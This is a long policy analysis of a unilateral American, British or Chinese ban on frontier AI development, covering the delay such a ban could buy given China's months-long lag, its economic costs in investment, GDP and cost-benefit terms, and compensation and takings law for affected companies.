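American companies also own much of the computing power in other countries. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. Congress could forbid them to host a banned project anywhere, but it would have to state clearly that the law applies abroad, because American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States.

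The chips come mainly from TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and China cannot yet replace either company. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

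### The gap in months

China is much closer to the frontier in the quality of its models than in computing power. Its best models are mostly open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a broad index of capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at four to seven months, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. For most of 2025 the institute's estimate had been six to ten months.

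The gap looks wider on some skills. In May 2026 Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3 and described the model as comparable to the best American ones. A joint assessment by the American and British governments put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. *How far behind are open models*, an online discussion, puts an earlier Kimi model ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

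Release dates can also understate the gap. In the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one estimate is less than two months, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and matched a Claude model from February. But Anthropic already had the stronger Mythos internally in February, which would make the real gap about six months. A ban on development would stop work on the best internal model rather than the best product, so seven months, the top of the British institute's range, is a reasonable figure to use.

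### What a British or Chinese ban would reach

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it also has large teams in California, and Google's largest data centres are in the United States. Whether a British ban would cover a project split in this way depends on clause 38 of ControlAI's draft, under which an activity takes place in Britain if a substantial part of its "technical, computational, operational or organisational steps" does.

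If a London team designed a model and Google trained it in Iowa, the ban could cover the whole project because the design work is technical. The word "or" in the draft suggests that a substantial part of one kind of step is enough, though a court might weigh all the steps together. The draft doesn't define "substantial". In copyright cases, British courts judge whether someone has copied a substantial part of a work more by the part's importance than by its length. If they took the same approach here, 50 researchers in London who supplied the main idea might count for more than 500 elsewhere who carried it out.

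Clause 38 also covers anyone who directs, controls or materially influences the British work. An executive in California who set the London team's technical goals could therefore commit the offence. Courts could consider who approved the funding, who allocated staff and chips, and who had the power to end the project. Arresting the executive would be difficult because the United States normally extradites people only for conduct that is also a crime under American law.

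The draft exempts work done wholly outside Britain, so Google could comply by moving the London part of the project to California. OpenAI and Anthropic also have London offices, but do most of their research in the United States. A British ban might slow Google while it reorganised, but it would hardly delay the first dangerous system, because two other leading developers would carry on. The draft would not cover the projects most likely to threaten British security.

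A Chinese ban would reach the closest followers but none of the leaders, so on its own it would not delay a system that an American company was about to build. It would be much more useful alongside an American ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers in other countries would then need a couple of years to catch up. The Chinese ban would also have to cover work that Chinese companies do abroad. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, which a law limited to data centres in China would not have covered.

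### How long an American ban would delay a dangerous system

An American ban would stop all the current leaders at once, so the delay depends on how long the best Chinese developer would take. Suppose the leading American developer is 12 months from a dangerous capability, such as AI that can do AI research without people, and the best Chinese developer is seven months behind. If the Chinese developer progresses as fast as the American one would have, it would reach the capability in 19 months, seven months later than the American developer would have without the ban.

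Now suppose that the Chinese developer can go only half as fast without the leader's papers, models and chips to learn from. Its 19 months of work take 38, and the ban has bought 26 months. In general:

> delay = (leader's remaining time + gap) ÷ follower's relative speed − leader's remaining time

The table applies this formula to a seven-month gap, rounded to whole months.

| Leader's remaining time | Delay if the follower keeps the same speed | Delay at three-quarters speed | Delay at half speed |
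|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 months | 11 months | 20 months |
| 12 months | 7 months | 13 months | 26 months |
| 24 months | 7 months | 17 months | 38 months |

If the follower keeps the same speed, an early ban causes no more delay than a late one. At half speed, starting the ban a month earlier adds a month of delay, because the follower has to do more of the work without help. The follower's speed matters more than the exact gap. With a gap of four months instead of seven, the 26 months would fall only to 20.

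The half-speed figure assumes that Chinese developers lose American help on the day the ban starts. If Congress stopped new training but left existing models on sale, Chinese companies could keep learning from those models until they caught up. They would close the seven-month gap at full speed and do the last 12 months' work at half speed, which would take 31 months in all. The delay would be 19 months.

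### How much Chinese developers depend on American ones

A developer can learn from a stronger model through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, and the White House says that Moonshot did so for Kimi K3.

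The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind because Chinese companies copy each new American model. It suggests that the American lead might be far larger than seven months without copying. But a steady lag is weak evidence, since two developers working independently at the same speed would also stay the same distance apart. According to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, a group of technology companies, later joined by OpenAI, rejected the charge that Kimi is built on stolen material. CEPA adds that every major lab uses distillation. Analysts told Fortune that copying was not the only reason for China's progress, and Osmonbekov also credits Chinese labs' more efficient use of computing power.

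The United States has acquired about seven times as much computing power as China since 2022. The world's total has grown 3.3-fold each year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and at that rate a sevenfold increase takes about 20 months. If progress depended only on a country's computing power, China would be roughly 20 months behind the United States instead of four to seven months.

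Chinese developers must be making up most of the difference in some other way. They may copy American models, use better methods, or devote a larger share of their chips to training because they have fewer customers to serve. An American ban would eventually end the copying, but it would not take away any better methods or the chips.

In its essay *2028*, Anthropic expects China to fall further behind if Washington stops both distillation and evasion of the export controls, and thinks these steps might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. If the lead grew over two years from six months to 18, the middle of that range, Chinese developers would have made 12 months of progress in 24, or half the American pace. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting its rivals, so this is better treated as an optimistic estimate of American control than as a forecast.

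More recent reporting suggests a smaller effect. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could be up to nine months behind American ones under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If the gap grew from seven months to nine over a year, Chinese developers would make ten months of progress in 12 months. At that speed, an American ban imposed 12 months before American developers would have reached the dangerous capability would delay that capability by about 11 months.

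Export controls have probably slowed China already. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) judges the effect substantial, but adds that the controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A company can gather enough chips for one good model even when the country is short of them. Chinese labs are also short of money. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in one year, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

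Smuggling weakens export controls on chips. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China, roughly a third of the country's total. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports. Better enforcement could therefore slow Chinese developers even if they kept their present methods.

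A US ban could also unintentionally speed up Chinese developers. American AI companies would need fewer new chips, so chipmakers would look for other buyers. If the US government let them sell to China, and Chinese developers then worked a quarter faster than the leading developer would have without the ban, the ban would gain only about three months. A ban meant to gain time therefore needs export controls at least as strict as today's, including on chips that foreigners rent in data centres abroad.

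### The delay and current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the dangerous period to begin very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if it could hire the best people in the world. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

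One of their simpler extrapolations puts the superhuman researcher in September 2027. Suppose every American developer stopped nine months earlier, in December 2026, with a seven-month lead. A Chinese developer would build one in April 2028 at the same speed, or in August 2029 at half speed. Even the later date would allow far less than the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* aims for. It would leave time for the 12-month treaty timetable Miotti proposed in 2023, if governments could keep to it, but the earlier date would leave very little room for delay. If Congress took until the autumn of 2027 to pass a ban, the superhuman researcher could already exist.

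These forecasts can change quickly. Less than three months before the update, even the group's most aggressive model gave a probability below 4% to the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR's work at Anthropic. METR's partly redacted report was the largest single reason for the change. Other forecasts vary widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics.

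A ban looks more effective on a longer forecast, but the estimate is less reliable. If the dangerous capability were three years away, half speed would delay it by 50 months. But that assumes Chinese developers would still be working at half speed seven years from now, despite having strong reasons to build their own chips and train their own researchers.

Lifland and colleagues also think that if an American company built a superhuman researcher soon, China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the model itself. Without a ban, a Chinese developer might then have the system within weeks of the American one, so the seven-month gap would be a poor guide to that case. A ban that stopped the American work early enough would prevent the theft.

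All these figures assume that American labs and their staff stay where they are. A team that took its methods to a country without a ban could continue as soon as it found enough chips, and it would not have seven months of research to catch up on.

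## What a unilateral halt would cost the country that adopts it

The cost of a national halt depends mostly on what the law stops. A country could ban only superintelligence, freeze new frontier training, ban new data centres, or withdraw models that people already use. A ban on superintelligence would take away nothing that people use today, whereas withdrawing current models could affect many people, since OpenAI's products alone have around a billion users. A cost estimate for one of these policies is therefore nearly useless for another.

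### What American companies are spending

Amazon expects capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. The total is up to $740 billion, roughly three quarters of US defence spending. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that $1 trillion is about 3% of American GDP, so $740 billion is about 2.2%.

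Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that the American AI build-out will require about $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032. Large technology companies increasingly rent data centres on long leases, so they would still owe some payments after a halt.

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, revised up from 3.4%. Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the revision to investment in AI and software and to consumer spending. A halt would not remove most of that growth. Much of the revision to investment came from new data on software prices (IANS, *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc*, 2026) rather than extra data centres.

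Imports also reduce AI's contribution to GDP. If a company buys $1 billion of servers and $800 million of the price goes abroad, investment rises by $1 billion but GDP by only $200 million. Net exports took 3.21 percentage points off third-quarter growth, partly because Asian factories make so much of the equipment, according to *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

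AI's contribution to growth is clearer over a longer period. Klein (2026) calculates in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings reached 2.5% of American GDP in the third quarter, up from an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. If the whole increase came after the end of 2024, it has added about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth before subtracting imports.

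AI has had less visible effect on productivity so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before. That is about the average rate since 1947. A halt would therefore probably cost the United States more at first in cancelled construction than in lost productivity.

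### How much of the spending serves training

A freeze on frontier training would let companies keep serving their customers. OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between research and use in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion that year on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, a 60/40 split.

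But these labs account for only part of the demand for chips. Epoch AI thinks the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs smaller companies' models and the systems that select which adverts and videos people see. If the five used 40–50% of the total and devoted half of it to research and training, frontier development accounted for 20–25% of AI compute. The same share of $740 billion is about $150–185 billion a year, or half a percent of GDP. A training freeze would not stop the rest of that spending.

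This estimate could be too low, because smaller developers also train models and because OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a growing share of the world's chips. It could also be too high if the law is narrow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. A freeze on large runs alone would directly prohibit about a tenth of such spending, though companies would also have much less reason to pay for experiments towards a model they are not allowed to train.

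Companies can also move chips from research to serving customers. If OpenAI did this with the half of its computing power that it uses for research, it would double its capacity to serve customers. Its computing power quadrupled in 2025, and if use grew at that rate, the freed chips would cover about six months of growth. OpenAI would need few new data centres in those months, so investment could fall by much more than the share that goes to training. Builders and chipmakers would lose that revenue, but customers would still get all the computing they wanted, possibly at a lower price.

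### The four policies compared

The table gives upper limits for the United States, because some of the $740 billion is spent on projects abroad and much of it buys imported equipment. American governments collect about a quarter of GDP in tax, so the estimates of lost revenue are a quarter of the lost investment. The last column assumes that a country withdrawing existing models would also stop training new ones.

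| Loss | Ban on superintelligence only | Freeze on frontier training | Ban on new data centres | Withdrawal of existing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment per year | Little at first | $150–185 billion | Up to $740 billion | Up to $370 billion |
| Output per year | Future gains only | Up to 0.5% of GDP, then slower improvement | Up to 2.2% of GDP | Up to 1.1% of GDP, plus work that AI does now |
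| Tax revenue per year | Little at first | Up to $45 billion | Up to $185 billion | $90 billion or more |
| Share prices and lenders | Lower hopes for AI companies | Developers lose most | Builders, chipmakers and their lenders lose most | Developers could default |
| Science and medicine | What only a superintelligence could discover | Help from better models | Scarcer computing power | Tools that researchers use today |
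| Military position | None, if nobody could control the system | Loss of the lead over time | Less computing power at home | Immediate loss of useful systems |

A ban that covered only superintelligence would cost money mainly by changing what investors expect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's filing as a plan that depends on recursive self-improvement, without which the company expects to lose to its rivals. A law that also forbade automated AI research would therefore damage Anthropic's prospects long before anyone built a superintelligence.

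Klein puts the combined market value of six large AI spenders (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX) at about $13.6 trillion. If a ban cut that by a tenth, shareholders would lose about $1.4 trillion. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion on 30 October 2026 without any new law, after investors became worried about AI spending and a poor forecast from Intel. The effect on output would be much smaller than the paper loss. If households cut their spending by three cents for every dollar of wealth they lost, a common rule of thumb, a $1.4 trillion loss would reduce spending by about $40 billion a year. If nobody could control a superintelligence, some of the lost share value would represent profits the companies would never have earned.

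Banning new data centres would cost far more and do less to stop dangerous research, which could continue in existing ones. It would also stop much of the spending on chips. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that many older data centres can't hold the newest AI equipment without extensive rebuilding, because one rack of AI servers can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with five to ten for a traditional rack. The cost would rise each year the ban lasted. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the American build-out to average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railways or electrification took.

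Some of the resources used to build data centres would go to other uses. Residential investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter as data centres displaced home building, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Builders and electricians who lost work on data centres could build houses, although probably not in the same places or within the same year.

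Lenders would have less time to adjust. Capital spending by the largest American cloud companies is set to exceed the cash from their operations in 2026, and they increasingly rely on leases, private credit and separate companies that borrow to build a single site. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a data-centre campus with a capacity of one gigawatt costs about $41 billion. If the owner borrowed 80% of that and a ban halved the value of the unfinished site, the owner would lose its entire $8 billion investment and the lenders would lose another $12 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these financing arrangements make it hard to see which investors, possibly including pension funds and insurers, would bear the loss.

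Withdrawing existing models would threaten their developers. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter and has roughly $800 billion of compute commitments, though another report puts the commitments at up to $567 billion (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The company must pay even if its customers leave (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), and its $131 billion of cash would cover only between a sixth and a quarter of what it has committed. Customers would probably lose more than Anthropic would, since most presumably value the models at more than they pay. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would avoid these losses by keeping current AI in use, though they admit that a halt would still hurt industry and financial markets and give up useful new capabilities.

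No one can sensibly put a dollar figure on the military loss, one of Leahy and Alfour's main worries. A training freeze would leave the armed forces with the models they have, so their position would worsen only as rivals caught up and passed them. If Congress exempted military work, it would protect that position but let the most dangerous research continue in secret.

### The cost to Britain

Britain has little frontier training to give up. If a freeze drove 5,000 AI researchers, each paid £300,000 a year, to move abroad, the country would lose £1.5 billion a year in pay, about 0.05% of its GDP, and the Treasury would lose about £600 million a year in income tax. Companies that sold services to the labs would also lose business, but the total would still be small compared with the American figures.

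The greater danger is that American companies might respond by withholding their models, as Reynolds fears. The estimate that the British economy could be up to £400 billion larger after ten years depends mainly on people *using* AI. If a ban cost Britain even a tenth of that gain, the loss would reach £40 billion a year by the tenth year, more than 25 times the lost salaries. To keep the cost of a ban low, the British government would therefore have to convince American developers that they could keep selling their existing products in Britain.

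Britain would lose more from a ban on new data centres than from a training freeze, because its hospitals, banks and shops could use the centres' computing power even if nobody in the country trained a frontier model. They could rent computing power abroad instead, so Britain would mainly lose the construction work and some control over its own data.

### Low and high estimates of growth

The long-run cost depends on how much growth better AI would bring, and economists' estimates of this differ by a factor of several hundred. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives one of the lowest. Acemoglu assumes that AI could help with about 20% of work tasks and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. If automation cuts the cost of these tasks by about 14%, productivity rises by about 0.66% over the decade. A one-year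 delay would then cost the United States about $22 billion in output in the first year.

Goldman Sachs economists made a much higher estimate in 2023, that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade. They assumed that AI could do up to a quarter of current work and that companies would adopt it widely. On that estimate, a year's delay would cost about $500 billion in the first year.

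The top of the range comes from Tom Davidson, who gave a tentative 30% chance that economic growth will exceed 30% a year for at least ten years before 2100, according to the online essay *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*. Growth that fast would require AI that could replace people in nearly all work, including AI research. Missing one year of it would cost the United States about $9 trillion.

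The 2.1% rise in productivity looks closer to the low estimates than the high ones, but it mostly reflects older models. Acemoglu's assumptions now look too cautious, since AI can do far more tasks than it could in 2024. The two lower estimates depend heavily on businesses adopting AI that already exists or soon will, so a country that froze training would lose only part of those gains. It would lose nearly all of the gains Davidson estimates, because they depend on the kind of AI that a halt is meant to prevent. Anyone who cites the highest estimate against a ban should therefore accept that the dangerous systems may be possible.

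### Charles Jones's method

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the ordinary methods of safety policy to the chance that AI kills everyone. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they decide, for example, whether to build a safer road. This "value of a statistical life" comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. Jones points out that, on that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. The calculation counts only people alive today.

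Spending a year's GDP on safety might still not be worthwhile, because the money might achieve little. Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and that spending could remove at most half of it. A whole year's GDP would remove only a quarter of the total risk. Even so, the best policy would be to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, in which the best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero a third of the time.

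A simple test shows when to spend nothing. Jones multiplies three things:

> share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate × years available × value of the removable risk, in years of GDP

In the main case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is above 1, so spending is worthwhile. If spending could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, the result would fall to 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

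The same method can test a two-year American freeze, treating its losses as the cost of lower risk. Suppose the freeze reduced investment by $170 billion a year, or $340 billion in total. Suppose the economy also lost half of the extra growth that Goldman Sachs expected, about $250 billion in the first year and $500 billion in the second, and then caught up. Suppose, too, that better models would have prevented 1% of American deaths, about 30,000 a year. At $10 million per death, that loss would come to $600 billion over two years. The total would be about $1.7 trillion, or 5% of a year's GDP.

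About 340 million people live in the United States, so lowering everyone's risk of death by one percentage point is worth about $34 trillion. The freeze would be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000. Many AI researchers put that chance at 5% or more, so the freeze would have to remove at most a hundredth of it.

Economists can fairly object that a value based on small risks to individuals may not apply to the death of everyone. Discussing an early version of Jones's paper, Lashkari (2023) stressed the huge uncertainty about its assumptions but advised against abandoning important problems for lack of data. Shulman and Thornley reach a conclusion similar to Jones's in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, arguing that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appeal to future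 generations.

The method can also favour taking the risk. In an earlier paper, Jones asked what chance of extinction people should accept in return for growth of 10% a year, and found that it was relatively large if AI also reduced death rates. This is because extra years of life keep their value as people get richer, while extra money matters less. The online essay that cites Davidson allows for some economic growth without advanced AI, and finds that this weakens the case for accepting a high risk. The option of a pause should weaken it too, because a country that can have most of the benefits a few years later has less reason to risk extinction to have them now.

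### What one country can remove

A lone country pays the full cost of its own halt, but it can't remove the risk from other countries' developers. For a national law, the calculation becomes:

> benefit = people × value of a life × total risk × share of the risk that the law removes

If the total risk is 1% and a worldwide halt would remove half of it, Americans would gain about $17 trillion, ten times what the two-year freeze costs them. If a freeze in the United States alone removed only a tenth as much risk, because Chinese developers later built similar systems, the gain would fall to $1.7 trillion, about what the freeze costs. If the Chinese systems were as dangerous as the American ones would have been and nobody used the extra months to make them safer, the gain would be close to zero.

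Jones's own assumptions are less favourable to acting alone. With only a tenth as much risk to remove, his test gives 0.3, and the best amount to spend is nothing. The freeze in the example does better because of the generous assumption that it removes all the risk a lone country can, at a cost of 5% of a year's GDP. A country acting alone therefore has strong reason to choose the policy that removes the most risk per dollar. A ban on new data centres does badly by that standard because it could cost more than four times as much investment as a training freeze and would still allow training in existing data centres.

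Britain would lose less, £3 billion in pay over two years. British officials value preventing a death at about £2 million, so that loss would be worthwhile if the halt lowered the risk of superintelligence killing all 69 million people in Britain by one in 46,000. But a British law might not achieve even that while OpenAI and Anthropic carried on in California.

Other countries would share the benefit of an American freeze without paying for it. About 96% of the people it protected would live outside the United States, and some foreign companies would gain customers from the American companies that had stopped training. If China froze training too, the United States would still pay its $1.7 trillion, but the two freezes together would remove much more of the risk.

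## What would be owed to companies that already built frontier systems

If a ban made a company's models or data centres worthless, its shareholders and lenders would bear the loss unless the government agreed to share it. Neither bill appears to offer that. ControlAI's draft has no compensation clause, and Sanders and Casar don't mention payment in their summary.

### What the texts do with existing models

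ControlAI's draft has no exemption for systems built before the ban, but it would leave most of them alone. Possession is not an offence, so a company that already had a superintelligence when the law took effect could store it as long as nobody ran it, though someone might steal it. Weaker models could stay on sale unless the Home Secretary intervened.

The harshest treatment comes after a conviction, when clause 17 requires the court to confiscate and destroy the models, data and hardware involved in the offence. The clause makes no exception for property owned by others. If a convicted developer had rented 4,000 H100 chips, the data centre's owner could lose about $125 million of equipment at 2025 prices, even if it suspected nothing. British drug law lets an owner argue against forfeiture before the court decides, and clause 17 should too.

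The American bill is stricter because it forbids possession of any system with a listed trait. Neither the sponsors' summary nor Reason's account of the text mentions an exemption for existing models or a grace period. The closest it comes to a transition rule is the supervised removal of dangerous capabilities. That may not work well, since a little more training often brings back dangerous knowledge that researchers have made a model "forget."

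A company dissolved under the bill's "corporate death penalty" would normally sell its assets to pay its creditors. The summary provides for destroying superintelligence but not lesser forbidden models, so Congress would need to keep those models out of the sale.

Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models on monitored chips. They want to preserve access to "current, safe AI applications", which leaves open who decides whether an existing model is safe.

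### Exempt, freeze, wind down or buy out

Exempting systems that existed before a ban is called grandfathering. It needs a cut-off date, and a badly chosen one could speed up development. If Parliament debated a bill for a year and exempted every model finished before the law took effect, developers would have a year to train as many as they could. A better rule would exempt only models finished by the day the bill was introduced, much as some British tax changes apply from the day the chancellor announces them.

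The law would also have to define when an old model becomes a new one, because developers keep training their models after release. A freeze would exempt a model only as it stands, with a small allowance for repairs. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training is 2.5% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, but only 0.02% of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is probably enough to fix faults in a large model but too little to turn it into the next generation. The limit would not stop customers from getting better results from the model with better software tools.

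Legislators sometimes give an industry time to close. Britain banned fur farming in November 2000 but let farmers continue until January 2003. A frontier developer could train several new models in two years, so an AI law would have to stop training immediately and allow extra time only for customers who need to replace a product.

The government could also buy the companies out. When Britain banned most handguns after the 1996 Dunblane school shooting, it paid owners for their guns and dealers for their stock, but not for the dealers' future business. Leaving out future business would make an AI buyout far cheaper, because investors value OpenAI at hundreds of billions of dollars based on what they expect it to earn, and its released models cost far less than that to train. A government that bought a model would also have to trust the seller not to keep a copy.

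### Claims under the US Constitution

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, which normally means market value. Courts treat taking over property differently from restricting its use. *TakeTok* (Marien 2025), an analysis of whether the United States must pay when it bans a foreign web service, describes two cases from the Second World War. The government had to compensate the owner of a coal mine it took over because of a strike, but it owed nothing to the owners of gold mines it ordered to close to free resources for copper mining. If Congress nationalised an AI lab, it would therefore almost certainly have to pay, but it might owe nothing for forbidding the lab to train new models.

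The same distinction applies to another of Sanders's proposals, in which the public would take shares in AI companies. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) argues that this would violate the Takings Clause. Even if it would, a ban that made the same shares worthless might not violate the clause.

When a rule only restricts property, courts usually apply the balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978). They consider how much the owner lost, whether the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. In that case, New York City had refused to let a railway company build an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The company received no compensation, partly because it could still use the station.

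In *Lucas* (1992), the Supreme Court set a stricter rule for total losses. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before South Carolina barred building on them. The Court held that a regulation is a taking if it leaves land with no economically viable use, unless the state's existing property or nuisance law already forbade the uses it bans. But the Court confined this rule to land and warned owners of other property that new regulation might make it worthless.

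Governments can also rely on a long line of cases about harmful uses. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer had built his brewery when making beer was legal. Kansas then banned beer, and the building's value fell from $10,000 to $2,500. The Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing, because a ban on using property in a way that endangers the community is not a taking. Marien notes that federal judges have more recently rejected claims over bans on video poker machines and rapid-fire gun triggers. The current status of this exception for harmful uses is uncertain, and Marien proposes that courts treat it as part of what an owner could reasonably expect.

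The closest precedent for AI may be the case of Allied-General, a company the Nixon administration encouraged to build a nuclear plant. Later administrations stopped the project because they feared the spread of nuclear weapons. Investors had spent more than $200 million, but a federal appeals court refused compensation, reasoning that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public.

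AI companies would argue that they could not have expected a ban. They could cite an executive order of 2 June 2026, which stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised compulsory licensing of new models. But ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls that ended public access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The order also made no promise about what Congress might do. A developer whose chief executive has warned of catastrophe would also struggle to persuade a judge that it could not have expected regulation.

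### Why trade secrets are different

Copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights, because an automated process produces them, so developers rely mainly on trade-secret law. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). The Environmental Protection Agency had used Monsanto's confidential data on pesticides to assess competitors' products. The Court held that this use could be a taking for the years in which the law had promised secrecy.

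Monsanto's case is of limited help to AI companies challenging a ban, because Monsanto complained that competitors benefited from its data, whereas a company that must stop training keeps its secrets. Laws that make developers publish information are more open to this kind of claim. xAI has brought a takings claim against California's AB 2013, which requires a summary of each model's training data. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any trade secret. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the law doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be. A company might therefore have a better claim against a law that requires very detailed disclosure than against a ban.

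Musser recommends that legislators give companies a way to claim compensation. In *Monsanto* the Supreme Court accepted a system that sent disputes over payment to arbitration. A Massachusetts law that could have exposed cigarette ingredients had no such system, and an appeals court struck it down in 2002. Companies can already sue the federal government for compensation, so a takings claim is more likely to cost Congress money than to stop a ban.

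### Claims in Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the Fifth Amendment, but it is bound by Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects possessions. The European Court of Human Rights normally expects a state that deprives someone of property to pay an amount reasonably related to its value. If the state only controls how the owner uses the property, the court asks whether the law strikes a fair balance between the interests of the owner and the public, and the state may not have to pay. In 2009 the court rejected complaints about Britain's ban on hunting with dogs, although Parliament had offered no compensation to businesses that depended on hunting.

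Even nationalisation need not be expensive. Britain took over its aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977 and paid for them at values based on a period more than three years earlier. The owners said this was far too little, but the European Court of Human Rights accepted the scheme in 1986. A British government that nationalised an AI lab could similarly base compensation on a date before the latest rise in AI valuations.

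ControlAI's draft would be easiest to defend where it requires officials to weigh the effect on the company. Before giving an emergency direction, the Home Secretary must consider its impact on lawful activities and whether milder measures would be enough. The draft does not require this for a suspension notice. Forfeiture from an innocent owner would be even harder to defend. In another 1986 case, the Strasbourg court let British customs keep smuggled gold coins that belonged to a German company, but it expected the state to consider whether the owner was at fault. Clause 17 does not let the judge consider this. British judges could declare the clause incompatible with the Convention, but could not strike it down.

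### Foreign investors and Germany's nuclear phase-out

Some foreign investors could bypass national courts. Many investment treaties let them take a state to international arbitration if it expropriates their property or treats them unfairly.

Germany's nuclear phase-out led to the best-known compensation claim after a safety ban. A 2002 law gave each reactor a quota of electricity it could produce before closing. The government extended the reactors' lives in December 2010, but after the Fukushima disaster in Japan three months later, it reversed course and set fixed closing dates, the last in 2022. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company that part-owned two of the reactors, began arbitration in 2012 and sought about €4.7 billion.

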